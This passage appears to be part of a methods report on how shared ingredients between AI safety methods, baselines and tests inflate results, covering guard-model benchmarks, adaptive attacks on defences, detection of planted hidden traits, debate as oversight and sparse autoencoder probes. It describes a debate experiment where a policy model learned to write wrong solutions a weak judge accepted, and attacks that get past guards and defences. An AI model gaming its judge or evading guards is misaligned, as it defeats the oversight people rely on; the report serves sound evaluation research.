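
### What other groups found

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, later tested AgentDoG alongside PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, two guards that check whether behaviour breaks a written policy. Each of the three has a benchmark that its developers built or that came from the same pipeline. These are their F1 scores:

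| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Each specialised guard beat the other two on its own benchmark. GPT-5.2, which has no benchmark among the three, came first or second on all of them. Pham and colleagues were also promoting a small guard of their own, but it did not lead on any of these benchmarks.

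Ordinary specialisation explains part of this pattern. PolicyGuard's score of 7.1 on ATBench mainly shows that it can't do a job its developers never trained it for. To separate skill at a job from familiarity with one benchmark, we need at least two benchmarks for the same job. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench come closest to this, since both involve written policies. PolicyGuard beats DynaGuard by 28 points on its own benchmark but trails by 3.5 on DynaGuard's.

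AgentDoG's score on ATBench was 22 points lower than in its developers' test, and GPT-5.2's was 24 points lower. A change in the benchmark or in the models' instructions would explain both drops, so AgentDoG's lower score is not evidence against AgentDoG, even though it looks like overfitting.

### When a shrinking lead is misleading

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, also includes tests on in-house and outside cases. SingGuard is a family of guards that check single requests and replies. Its developers listed 185 risks and had 74 language models write training examples. They used a similar pipeline, with different prompts, to create a test of 63,431 requests, and removed any requests that closely resembled the training data. For an outside test, they adapted 3,435 requests from five public benchmarks.

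On the home-made test, the largest SingGuard model had an F1 score of 97.0, 12.2 points ahead of the best rival, a newer version of AgentDoG. On the outside test it scored 91.3 and led the same rival by 6.6 points, about half as much, but the drop may not be due to overlap between the method and the home-made test.

F1 also depends on the share of unsafe requests, however, which is about 46% in the home-made test and 67% in the outside one. A guard that flagged every request would score 63 on the home-made test and 81 on the outside test. Because the outside test leaves a smaller gap between that score and 100, a guard with the same real advantage would have a smaller lead there.

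The numbers of cases and the published precision and recall allow us to calculate false alarms directly:

| Share of harmless requests flagged | Home-made test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard (largest model) | 4% | 33% |
| Newer AgentDoG | 20% | 73% |

Both guards caught nearly all the unsafe outside requests, so they differed mainly in false alarms. SingGuard's advantage there grew from 15 points on the home-made test to 40 on the outside requests. The home-made test greatly understated how often SingGuard would raise false alarms for honest users, but it did not exaggerate SingGuard's lead over this rival.

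The outside test is also less independent than it appears, because the requests came from other people but Ant Group still defined what counted as an unsafe request. Its researchers kept only requests that matched a risk on their own list, and the same panel of seven models set the labels in both tests. Two of those models had also checked the training data.

The original AgentDoG had an F1 score of only 18.2 on the outside requests. This is weak evidence against it, because its developers trained it to read full records of an agent's work, and these were single requests with no record.

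### Old prompts and new ones

Guards can also become fitted to benchmarks that their developers did not write. Public test prompts may end up in training data, or developers may keep adjusting a guard until it does well on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

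These figures mix two effects. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. A guard that lets nearly everything through will therefore do moderately well on the public set and badly on the new one without having memorised anything. Young also reports how each guard did on all the harmful prompts and all the harmless ones. If we assume that a guard treated the ten new harmless prompts like the others, we can estimate the share of harmful prompts it caught in each set:

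| Guard model | All public prompts, correct | All new prompts, correct | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

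Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop nearly disappears after this correction. The model caught few harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard's drop remains, at about 61 points, so the mix of prompts did not cause it.

Overfitting is one possible explanation, and harder prompts are another. The public prompts tend to ask for something openly harmful, while Young placed many of the new requests in a plausible professional setting. A guard trained on neither set could still do much worse on the new prompts. A few of the new prompts may also be hard to label. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and many companies would want a guard to allow it.

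If difficulty were the only cause, we would expect the guards that did better on the old prompts to do better on the new ones too. But Granite Guardian 3.3 caught fewer of the old harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard and about 14 points more of the new ones. With 135 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Overfitting by Qwen3Guard would explain the reversal, but so would IBM, which makes Granite Guardian, defining harm more strictly than Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove that the public prompts were in any guard's training data. New prompts worded as plainly as the old ones would test that better.

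A buyer should judge a guard by how many new harmful prompts it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, and treat the size of the drop from its published score as a warning about that score. Young recommends choosing guards mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts, which is risky because even a guard that guessed at random would show no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2's score dropped very little, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and handled only about two-thirds of the harmless ones correctly.

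The new prompts also reflect one person's ideas, and Young notes that they may lean towards styles expected to get past the guards. They are useful because they are independent of the guards' developers, but they aren't a random sample of what real attackers will write. The guards might rank differently on 145 prompts by another author.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Published lists of attacks cause a similar problem for defences in general, because developers can adjust a defence until it stops everything on the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences with attacks designed against them. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported were mostly near zero.

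Overlap does not account for all of that difference, because an attacker who studies a defence and has plenty of computing power is harder to stop than any fixed list of attacks, even one the defence's developers have never seen. The original rates may still be accurate for attackers who only reuse old material. But a company that expects determined attackers can learn very little from those rates, even about which defence to buy. The new rates are no better for choosing a defence, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks and did not set out to rank them.

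### Models with a trait planted on purpose

Some safety methods are meant to detect hidden traits in a model, such as a false belief or a tendency to give harmful advice. Researchers usually don't know whether an ordinary model has such a trait, so they plant one by further training and check whether a detector can find it. That training is then part of how the test task is built. If it leaves a mark that naturally occurring traits would not leave, a detector that looks for the mark will seem better than it is.

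In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such a mark in 33 models with planted traits. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking a cake, from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had learned to prefer cats.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers called activations for each one. Minder and colleagues fed 10,000 random web texts to each model and to the version from before the planting. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated:

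trace = average of (activations after training − activations before training)

The trace was related to cakes or cats even though the web texts were not. When Minder and colleagues translated it into words, usually 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. When they added an amplified copy of the trace to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training documents.

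They then asked GPT-5 to investigate each model. One version of the investigator received information from the trace and could ask the models from before and after the planting five questions. A black-box version, which saw only ordinary answers, could ask fifty. A second language model graded the investigators' conclusions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the investigator had recognised the general topic or aim.

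| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trace | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the trace | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues present a 52-point lead over a black-box baseline, achieved with a tenth of the questions, as a warning about the test models rather than as a strong result for a new detector. Because every training document shared a topic, a model could do better in training by always leaning slightly towards that topic, even in unrelated text. When they removed the trace from three models trained on false facts, all three became worse at predicting their training documents. Two also became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the trace was a form of overfitting. The third had changed so much in training that its result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

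A detector that reads activations can pick up this constant leaning directly. A black-box investigator sees only what the model writes, where the leaning may be too weak to notice. The recipe therefore helps the detector much more than the investigator. This advantage doesn't explain every result, since black-box investigators did very well on the word-hiding models, whose outputs openly revealed that they were playing a game.

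Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes much of the trace. In another experiment with three small models, Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added different amounts of web text. Adding only 4,000 pieces weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000, none of the investigators averaged more than 2 out of 5, so the investigator with the trace could no longer score much higher than the others.

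The mixture can also weaken the trait. One of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, learned the false facts less thoroughly when its training included web text, so a detector might fail on it because there was less to find. The effect was much smaller in the other two. Anyone comparing detectors on mixed models therefore needs to check that the trait is still there.

Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and a weaker trace after training for a specialised field than after narrow training. A detector's success on narrowly trained models is therefore poor evidence that it could find a trait that emerged during broad training. It is much better evidence that the detector could help a company find out whether someone has retrained an open model on a narrow set of documents, because that model and the test models would have had the same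 kind of training.

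## What does a comparison with a close relative of the method tell us?

The overlaps described so far have mostly been between a method and its test. A method can also share ingredients with its baseline, which is useful because an experimenter who changes one thing and holds everything else fixed knows what caused any difference in the result. This is why the placebo in a drug trial looks and tastes like the drug.

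Research on search agents, which answer questions by searching the web, shows what can go wrong without such control. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) added one unreliable page to an agent's real search results and checked whether its answer became unsafe. They compared a simple design, in which the model chooses when to search, with a "deep research" design that breaks the question into parts and reviews its findings before searching again. With GPT-4.1-mini and up to nine searches allowed, the simple agent gave unsafe answers in 74.3% of trials and the deep research agent in 57.0%.

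But the simple agent often stopped after very few searches. When Dong and colleagues made both agents use all nine searches, the rates fell to 36.7% for the simple agent and 46.2% for deep research. In the original comparison, the agents had differed in both their design and how much they searched, and controlling for the amount of searching reversed the ranking.

### What an ablation leaves open

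An ablation applies the same control to the parts of a single method. It measures what one part adds, given the rest, but it can't show that the rest is worth having. The lead over a rival has two components:

lead over a rival = gain from the added part + (score without that part − rival's score)

The ablation measures only the gain from the added part. In the invented results for the office filter, the complete filter let through 10 attacks in 100, and the version that couldn't see the user's request let through 18, a difference of eight. Another group's filter let through 14, so the complete filter was only four better. If the other group's filter had let through 5, the ablation would still have shown a gain of eight, but the complete filter would have been five worse than the other group's.

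Some rival techniques are almost as similar to the proposed method as an ablation would be. AutoSafe's developers, for example, used Reflection as a baseline. Both methods have an agent check its actions and try again, so AutoSafe's lead over Reflection is little evidence on whether that approach is a good one. Two areas of safety research have relied heavily on such baselines, and in both, researchers later tested against baselines that didn't share the method's assumptions.

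### Debate against a single adviser

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. Its proponents hope each side will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters normally assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy therefore keeps most of debate's set-up, including the strong model, the judge and the assigned sides. The main difference is that the model has no opponent.

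Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested a simpler setup in which the judge answered alone. They used nine sets of two-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, each served as the judge.

| Type of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
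|---|---|---|
| About an article that the judge cannot see | Debate better | Debate better for three judges, no better for the weakest |
| Text questions, with nothing hidden from the judge | Debate better | Debate better for one judge, no clear difference for one, worse for two |
| Questions with images (one judge) | Debate better | No clear difference |

The right-hand column shows a clear benefit from debate mainly where the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't read. Even there, judges did best when they read the article themselves. A reader who saw only the middle column would think that debate helps everywhere.

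Kenton and colleagues said that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant was assigned which answer to argue for. If that answer is wrong in half the cases, a judge who believes whatever it reads will be right 50% of the time. On the text questions with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer 84% of the time when it could choose for itself, so the same judge would then be right 84% of the time. Part of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from making the consultant argue for answers it would not have chosen.

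They also tested "open" consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen, and a version of debate in which one debater does the same. Debate no longer had an overall advantage. On the article questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. But when the strong model had chosen the wrong answer, judges did much better with debate. Those errors are the most important ones for supervision to catch, so debate may still be the safer choice even though its average accuracy was lower.

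Kenton and colleagues assigned the consultant's answers to represent a worst case, in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That's reasonable to test, but most people who consult a model are in a different position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, and in everyday use nobody assigns the model a wrong answer half the time.

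### Later tests of debate

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose open consultancy as their main baseline to avoid weakening it by forcing a model to argue for false claims. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution and why. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judge by averaging two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones.

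Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. For one of the three, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This rule is plausible, but Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs aren't enough to establish it.

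In their ablation, removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so anyone using debate to label answers can save money by asking for a single critique. The ablation doesn't show whether that critique is worth its cost, so the comparison with open consultancy was necessary. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap, so debate's advantage there wasn't simply due to extra compute.

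For the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, so the simpler method of taking the critic's word would have worked about as well. The reason to keep a judge is that a more capable critic might one day be dishonest, but the critics in the main experiments were free to argue for what they believed. An experiment in which some critics lie would better test what the judge adds.

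*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the judges' own earlier answers as the baseline. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, then chose again after an exchange or a group discussion. Among individual judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its 16-point gain could be a return towards chance. The 9-point difference between the two final scores is probably a fairer estimate of what debate added over consultancy.

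Language models benefited less consistently. When they judged without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. Debate's value to human judges is therefore weak evidence that it will help automated ones.

The most encouraging result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. In the baseline, the judge received only the solution. In the debate version, it also received a critique, and the Gemini model learned to write both solutions and critiques. The baseline soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared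 with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed close to its peak for much longer.

The two versions shared a judge, a starting model and a set of problems. This does little harm because the accuracy figures came from an answer key that wasn't used to train either version. A more serious concern is that the debate version had a quarter of the other version's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solving problems, so some of its resistance to fooling the judge might just be slower learning. It also needed a word limit on critiques, because in early trials the critic learned to win by writing at length.

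This experiment also shows that the result of an ablation depends on the rest of the setup. Letting the solver reply to the critique did not help with the normal judge, but it improved accuracy when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. Running the ablation with only one of these judges would have been misleading about whether a reply helps in general.

### Autoencoders against other autoencoders

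Researchers who study the inside of language models have had a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers in which almost every entry is zero. The hope is that each remaining entry, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept. In the standard version, training minimises:

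loss = error in rebuilding the activations + λ × total size of the features

The constant λ controls how strongly the training favours short descriptions over accurate ones. From 2023 onwards, researchers published improved designs and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt the activations from a given number of features. Such comparisons can show which autoencoder is better, but not whether anyone should use one, because every design compared assumes that a few features describe the activations well, and the score closely follows the training goal.

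*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding from a model's activations whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The usual tool for such tasks is a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

For each task, they picked the best of five ordinary types of probe on one set of data and scored it on another. They then added probes built on autoencoder features and repeated the procedure. Any improvement would measure what autoencoders add for someone who already has the ordinary probes. Because they chose and scored the probes on different data, the optimizer's curse didn't inflate the result.

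The autoencoder probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score fell slightly. Autoencoders brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce or mostly of one class. In direct comparisons with an ordinary linear probe, they also did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on data that differed from the training examples. Performance rose slightly across eight designs released over about 14 months, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

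### Equal treatment that wasn't fair

In 2024, an Anthropic team reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the team used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text and, for the baseline, did the same with each raw activation. This step suits only the features, even though sharing it makes the comparison look well controlled. A feature's highest value may mark where its concept appears in the text, but a single raw activation usually doesn't correspond to a concept.

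When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest value of each feature across a text themselves, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that combined information from the whole text in a way suited to raw activations. Holding a step fixed is fair only if the step works reasonably well for both methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, recall that they were repeatedly misled by promising results, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

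Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety task, detecting harmful requests, including some disguised in ways absent from the training data. Linear probes were almost perfect. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

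The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had helped the team find formatting quirks in the data that a probe could have exploited. The team removed these quirks before the test. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned them and done worse on new requests. Autoencoders may therefore be valuable for exploring data even if they make poor detectors.

### What has changed since 2025

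*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline still matters. Its method calculates features by solving a small optimisation problem for each input. The method beat a standard autoencoder on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Against an ordinary probe on the raw activations, it won on six of the eight, and its average lead was 0.2 points. Most of the gain over the autoencoder therefore only made up for the autoencoder's shortfall against the probe.

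*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduced a design that beat both rival autoencoders and raw activations on SAEBench, a benchmark made for autoencoders. On the 113 tasks from 2025, the gains were marginal. Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless argue that improved autoencoders, including their own, have answered the earlier objections. They may be right about the problem they chose, getting the most information out of a small number of features. That limit suits a tool designed to pack each concept into a few features, but someone who only wants to detect harmful requests has no reason to accept it, because an ordinary linear probe can use every activation.

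A close relative can also reveal a problem that other comparisons miss. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed part of an autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest as usual. If learning that part mattered, the scores should have dropped sharply. They hardly changed:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
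|---|---|---|
| How well short descriptions explain the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Either the learned part adds little, or the usual measures can't detect what it adds. An experiment with artificial activations, whose true features were known, suggests that the measures are at least part of the problem. Three of four designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, the partly random versions could still learn, and one had considerable room to do so because it let each feature's direction move a limited distance from its random starting point.

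Better measures may help distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones. On two sets of images with labelled concepts, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that one existing measure scored an untrained autoencoder higher than trained ones, while several newer measures clearly separated the two. A measure should at least be able to do this, but that doesn't show that a trained autoencoder is more useful than a linear probe.

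### A weak baseline and a dependent one

A baseline is weak if it performs much worse than the best alternative researchers could have used, and dependent if it shares the proposed method's assumptions. These faults have different remedies, though people often treat them as one.

The best count of weak baselines comes from physics. Engineers use programs called solvers to calculate how air or water flows, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver on equations related to fluids. They left out one popular type of network that researchers already knew was slower. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat the standard solver, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

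They called a baseline weak if it broke either of two rules. The first rule requires a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. Any standard solver runs faster at a coarser setting, and the difference can be many times over, so a fast, rough network can easily beat a solver set to be slow and precise. The second rule requires a solver that is efficient for the equation being solved, since a poor choice can be hundreds of times slower than a good one.

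McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver beat the network in seven. They focused on highly cited papers, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The 79% also covers only papers that claimed a win in one area of physics. Still, the papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, as we would expect if weak baselines had inflated the improvements in the other papers.

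The solvers in this review were mostly weak baselines, but they came from decades of numerical mathematics and did not rely on the networks' assumptions, so the remedy was to choose a better solver or a coarser setting. Autoencoders often had the reverse problem. The newest rival design could be a strong competitor by the standards of autoencoders, but even a perfect version of it could not test the assumption that all the designs shared. A linear probe could test it, although it is older and far simpler. Consultancy with assigned answers was both weak and dependent on debate's assumptions, which is why it made debate look so much better than it was.

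In the earlier example of the hundred hazards, replacing baseline B with the independent baseline A would have removed the dependence but weakened the baseline, since B caught 64 hazards and A caught 58. C was the best choice because it was independent and caught 75. Trivial rules and human reviewers can also provide independent comparisons, but researchers need to check how good those are too.

### When sharing is the right choice

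Shared parts are useful for finding faults. The best-known warning against them concerns the "inverse crime", described earlier. David Colton and Rainer Kress justified the warning by arguing that working backwards through the formula that created the data can make the problem trivial. Wirgin replied that it isn't always trivial, and that sharing the formula can expose a flaw that an unrelated formula would hide.

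A small example based on Wirgin's algebra shows how. Suppose an instrument's reading depends on a hidden quantity x, which lies between 0 and 1:

reading = x − x²

If x is 0.3, the reading is 0.21. Working backwards with the same formula gives two answers, 0.3 and 0.7, so the experimenter learns that one reading is not enough to determine x. Someone who uses the cruder formula "reading = x" gets only 0.21, which is 30% too low, and has no indication that a second solution exists.

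Wirgin also concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not interpret the data with an unrelated formula. This is less persuasive as advice about testing. Nobody knows the exact formula behind real data, so users may face errors like the 30% one. A test that shares the method's formula shows whether the method works when its assumptions are true, but not how much accuracy it loses when they are slightly false.

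The office filter's engineers should therefore test it first in their own mock bank, where faults are easy to find, and then in an outside test. An ablation in the same mock bank is also a sensible way to decide whether an expensive part is worth keeping, though that part may be more or less useful at a real bank.

A baseline that shares assumptions with the method can also provide an upper bound. Kenton and colleagues trained another copy of the model using the answer key as the reward, and this copy reached 77.3%. The answer key also scored the test, but nobody was proposing this copy as a new method. They used it to estimate how well the model could do with a perfect judge. Debate peaked at 74.7%, covering 45% of the distance from the baseline's 72.6% to that estimate, which is more informative than the 2-point gain alone.

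Finally, researchers may have no other acceptable test. Dong and colleagues added a page written by a language model to the search results that the agent received, because pushing misleading pages up the rankings of a real search engine might have harmed ordinary users.

### Wording a conditional claim

A result from a shared set-up can still be true and useful if it is stated with its conditions. Dong and colleagues do this well. Their highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a design that always searched for the user's exact question. They say their rates measure how susceptible an agent is in a controlled simulation, and are "not a direct estimate" of how often agents fail in the real world.

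The difference is large because the simulation always supplies a misleading page. A real-world rate would need another factor:

unsafe answers per search = share of searches that return a misleading page × share of those that lead to an unsafe answer

The 90.5% relates only to the second factor. In a separate sample of real searches, Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of the top results came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. It would still be wrong to multiply the two figures, because a typical content farm is less misleading about the user's question than a page written for the test. In another check, turning search on changed a small Qwen model's yes-or-no answers to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

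They also kept a case only if that same small model had failed it, which tends to raise the measured rates. Other choices probably lowered them. The agent saw only one misleading page, always at the end of the list, and agents that searched several times saw it only after the first search. The rates are therefore useful for comparing agents facing the same threat, but not for predicting how many customers will receive unsafe advice.

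For the office filter, "the filter stops three-quarters of attacks" would be too broad. A better version would be "in the mock bank where we trained it, the filter reduced successful attacks from 40 in 100 to 10 in 100, compared with no filter". This version includes the overlap and the baseline, and doesn't imply that the result holds for other banks. If the filter was compared only with an earlier version of itself, the sentence should include that, because readers will otherwise assume that the engineers compared it with the best alternative.

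Stating the condition often takes only a few words. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises the earlier experiments on debate by saying that judges are less accurate under consultancy when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A reader whose adviser is usually right can see from the last clause that the result may not apply to them.

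## How can one find out whether overlap is driving a result?

Finding overlap in a paper takes only careful reading, but finding out whether it produced the result takes new runs.

### List the ingredients

Start by writing down everything that went into the method, each baseline and the test. For the office filter and one rival, the list might look like this:

| Ingredient | The filter | The rival filter | The test |
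|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Mock bank | Records from a real bank | Mock bank |
| Attack cases | The engineers' list of five frauds | Past frauds | The engineers' list of five frauds |
| Safe or unsafe verdicts | Judge model X | Fraud investigators | Judge model X |
| Underlying language model | Model Y | Model Y | Model Y plays the supplier |
| How the settings were chosen | Best score in the mock bank | Defaults | – |

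The mock bank, the fraud list and judge model X each appear under the filter and the test but not under the rival, so any of them could inflate the filter's lead. Model Y appears under all three. If it handles a certain kind of invoice poorly, both filters may miss the same frauds, and a test in which model Y writes the supplier's messages may never include those frauds.

Papers often scatter these details, for example by naming the judge in the main text and the model that wrote the training data in an appendix. Exact model names are worth recording, because a judge can favour models trained on a related model's outputs as well as those trained on its own. If the paper doesn't say how the researchers chose their settings, that is worth recording as "not stated", because choosing them by trying ten variants on the test is an overlap even when nothing else is shared.

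Some shared ingredients are harmless. The filter and the test could use the same table of exchange rates without favouring any competitor, as long as the rates are right. For each shared ingredient, one can ask what mistake it could contain and which competitor would benefit from that mistake. The answer is only a suspicion, and it may be wrong. For example, PDM-Closed kept its lead on ordinary scenes even without the traffic formula it shared with its test.

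### Test each method on both simulators

Suppose researchers built method A with one simulator and method B with another. A crossed evaluation runs both methods on both simulators, which gives four scores and one useful number:

crossed difference = (A − B on A's simulator) − (A − B on B's simulator)

If neither simulator favours its own method, A's lead is the same on both and the crossed difference is zero, apart from chance. The methods' true values cancel, and so does anything that makes one simulator harder for both. Apart from noise, only the test-specific errors, b, remain:

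crossed difference = [b(A) on A's simulator − b(A) on B's] + [b(B) on B's simulator − b(B) on A's]

Each bracket is a home advantage, meaning how much better a method scores in its own simulator than in the other one. The formula gives only the sum of the two advantages, so it can detect overlap bias but can't identify which simulator is more accurate.

The technique dates back to 2005, when Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, built three simulated customers from records of real travel bookings and trained a flight-booking system with each. The simplest customer based its replies only on the system's last action. The system trained with it scored 129.9 on that customer, 20% more than the best of four hand-written systems had scored with real people, but 62.9 on the most sophisticated customer. It had learned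 to repeat details back without asking anything, which worked only because the simple customer usually replied anyway. All three systems did about equally well with the simple customer, so testing with that customer alone would have hidden the fault.

### A worked example

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, carried out a larger version with six simulated users who wanted to find or book a restaurant. Three decided what to say next by hand-written rules, and three had learned this from real conversations. They also differed in how they worded it: some filled in templates, some retrieved sentences that people had written, and some generated new ones. Shi and colleagues trained a system with each user and tested it on all six, with 200 conversations per combination. They also had 100 people try each system and report whether it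 had solved their problem, counting "partially" as half. The table shows success rates in percent, with a column for each system, named after its training user:

| User in the test | Rules, templates | Rules, retrieved | Rules, generated | Learned, templates | Learned, retrieved | Learned, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Rules, retrieved | 54.0 | 90.0 | 78.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
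| Rules, generated | 72.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 35.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Learned, templates | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 73.0 |
| Learned, retrieved | 92.5 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 93.5 | 63.0 |
| Learned, end to end | 77.0 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| People | 81.4 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 60.7 |

Let A be the system trained with the "rules, templates" user and B the one trained with "rules, generated". A leads B by 18.5 points when both are tested with the user A was trained with, and trails by 22.5 with the user B was trained with. The crossed difference is 18.5 − (−22.5) = 41 points, and the limited number of conversations would account for only about 9 points either way. At least one system clearly benefited from being tested with the user it was trained with.

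The 41 points would be the same whether all of the advantage belonged to A or to B. Results from people settled the matter. They solved 9 points more of their problems with B than with A, so B was better, but by much less than its own simulated user suggested.

A crossed difference can also arise because one test is too easy. A leads the system trained with the "learned, templates" user by 67 points on A's own user and trails it by half a point on the other, so the crossed difference is 67.5. But five of the six systems scored above 96% with the "learned, templates" user, which left no room for a large lead. Evidence of overlap is stronger when the lead clearly reverses, as it did between A and B, than when it disappears on an easy test.

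The simulators in a crossed evaluation should also differ in the ingredient suspected of driving the result. With the three rule-based users, the systems trained with learned users succeeded at most 36% of the time, though people reported success rates of 61% to 82%. Shi and colleagues found that the learned users rarely asked whether there was anything else on offer, so these systems had little practice with the question. A crossed evaluation limited to the three learned users would have missed this weakness, because all three rarely asked it.

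Shi and colleagues recommend testing on several simulators and averaging the results when researchers can't afford tests with people. Here the top two systems and the worst one were the same in the average as in the tests with people. But the average depends on the mix of simulated users. Half of them followed rules, so the "learned, templates" system averaged 62%, well below the 78% that people reported.

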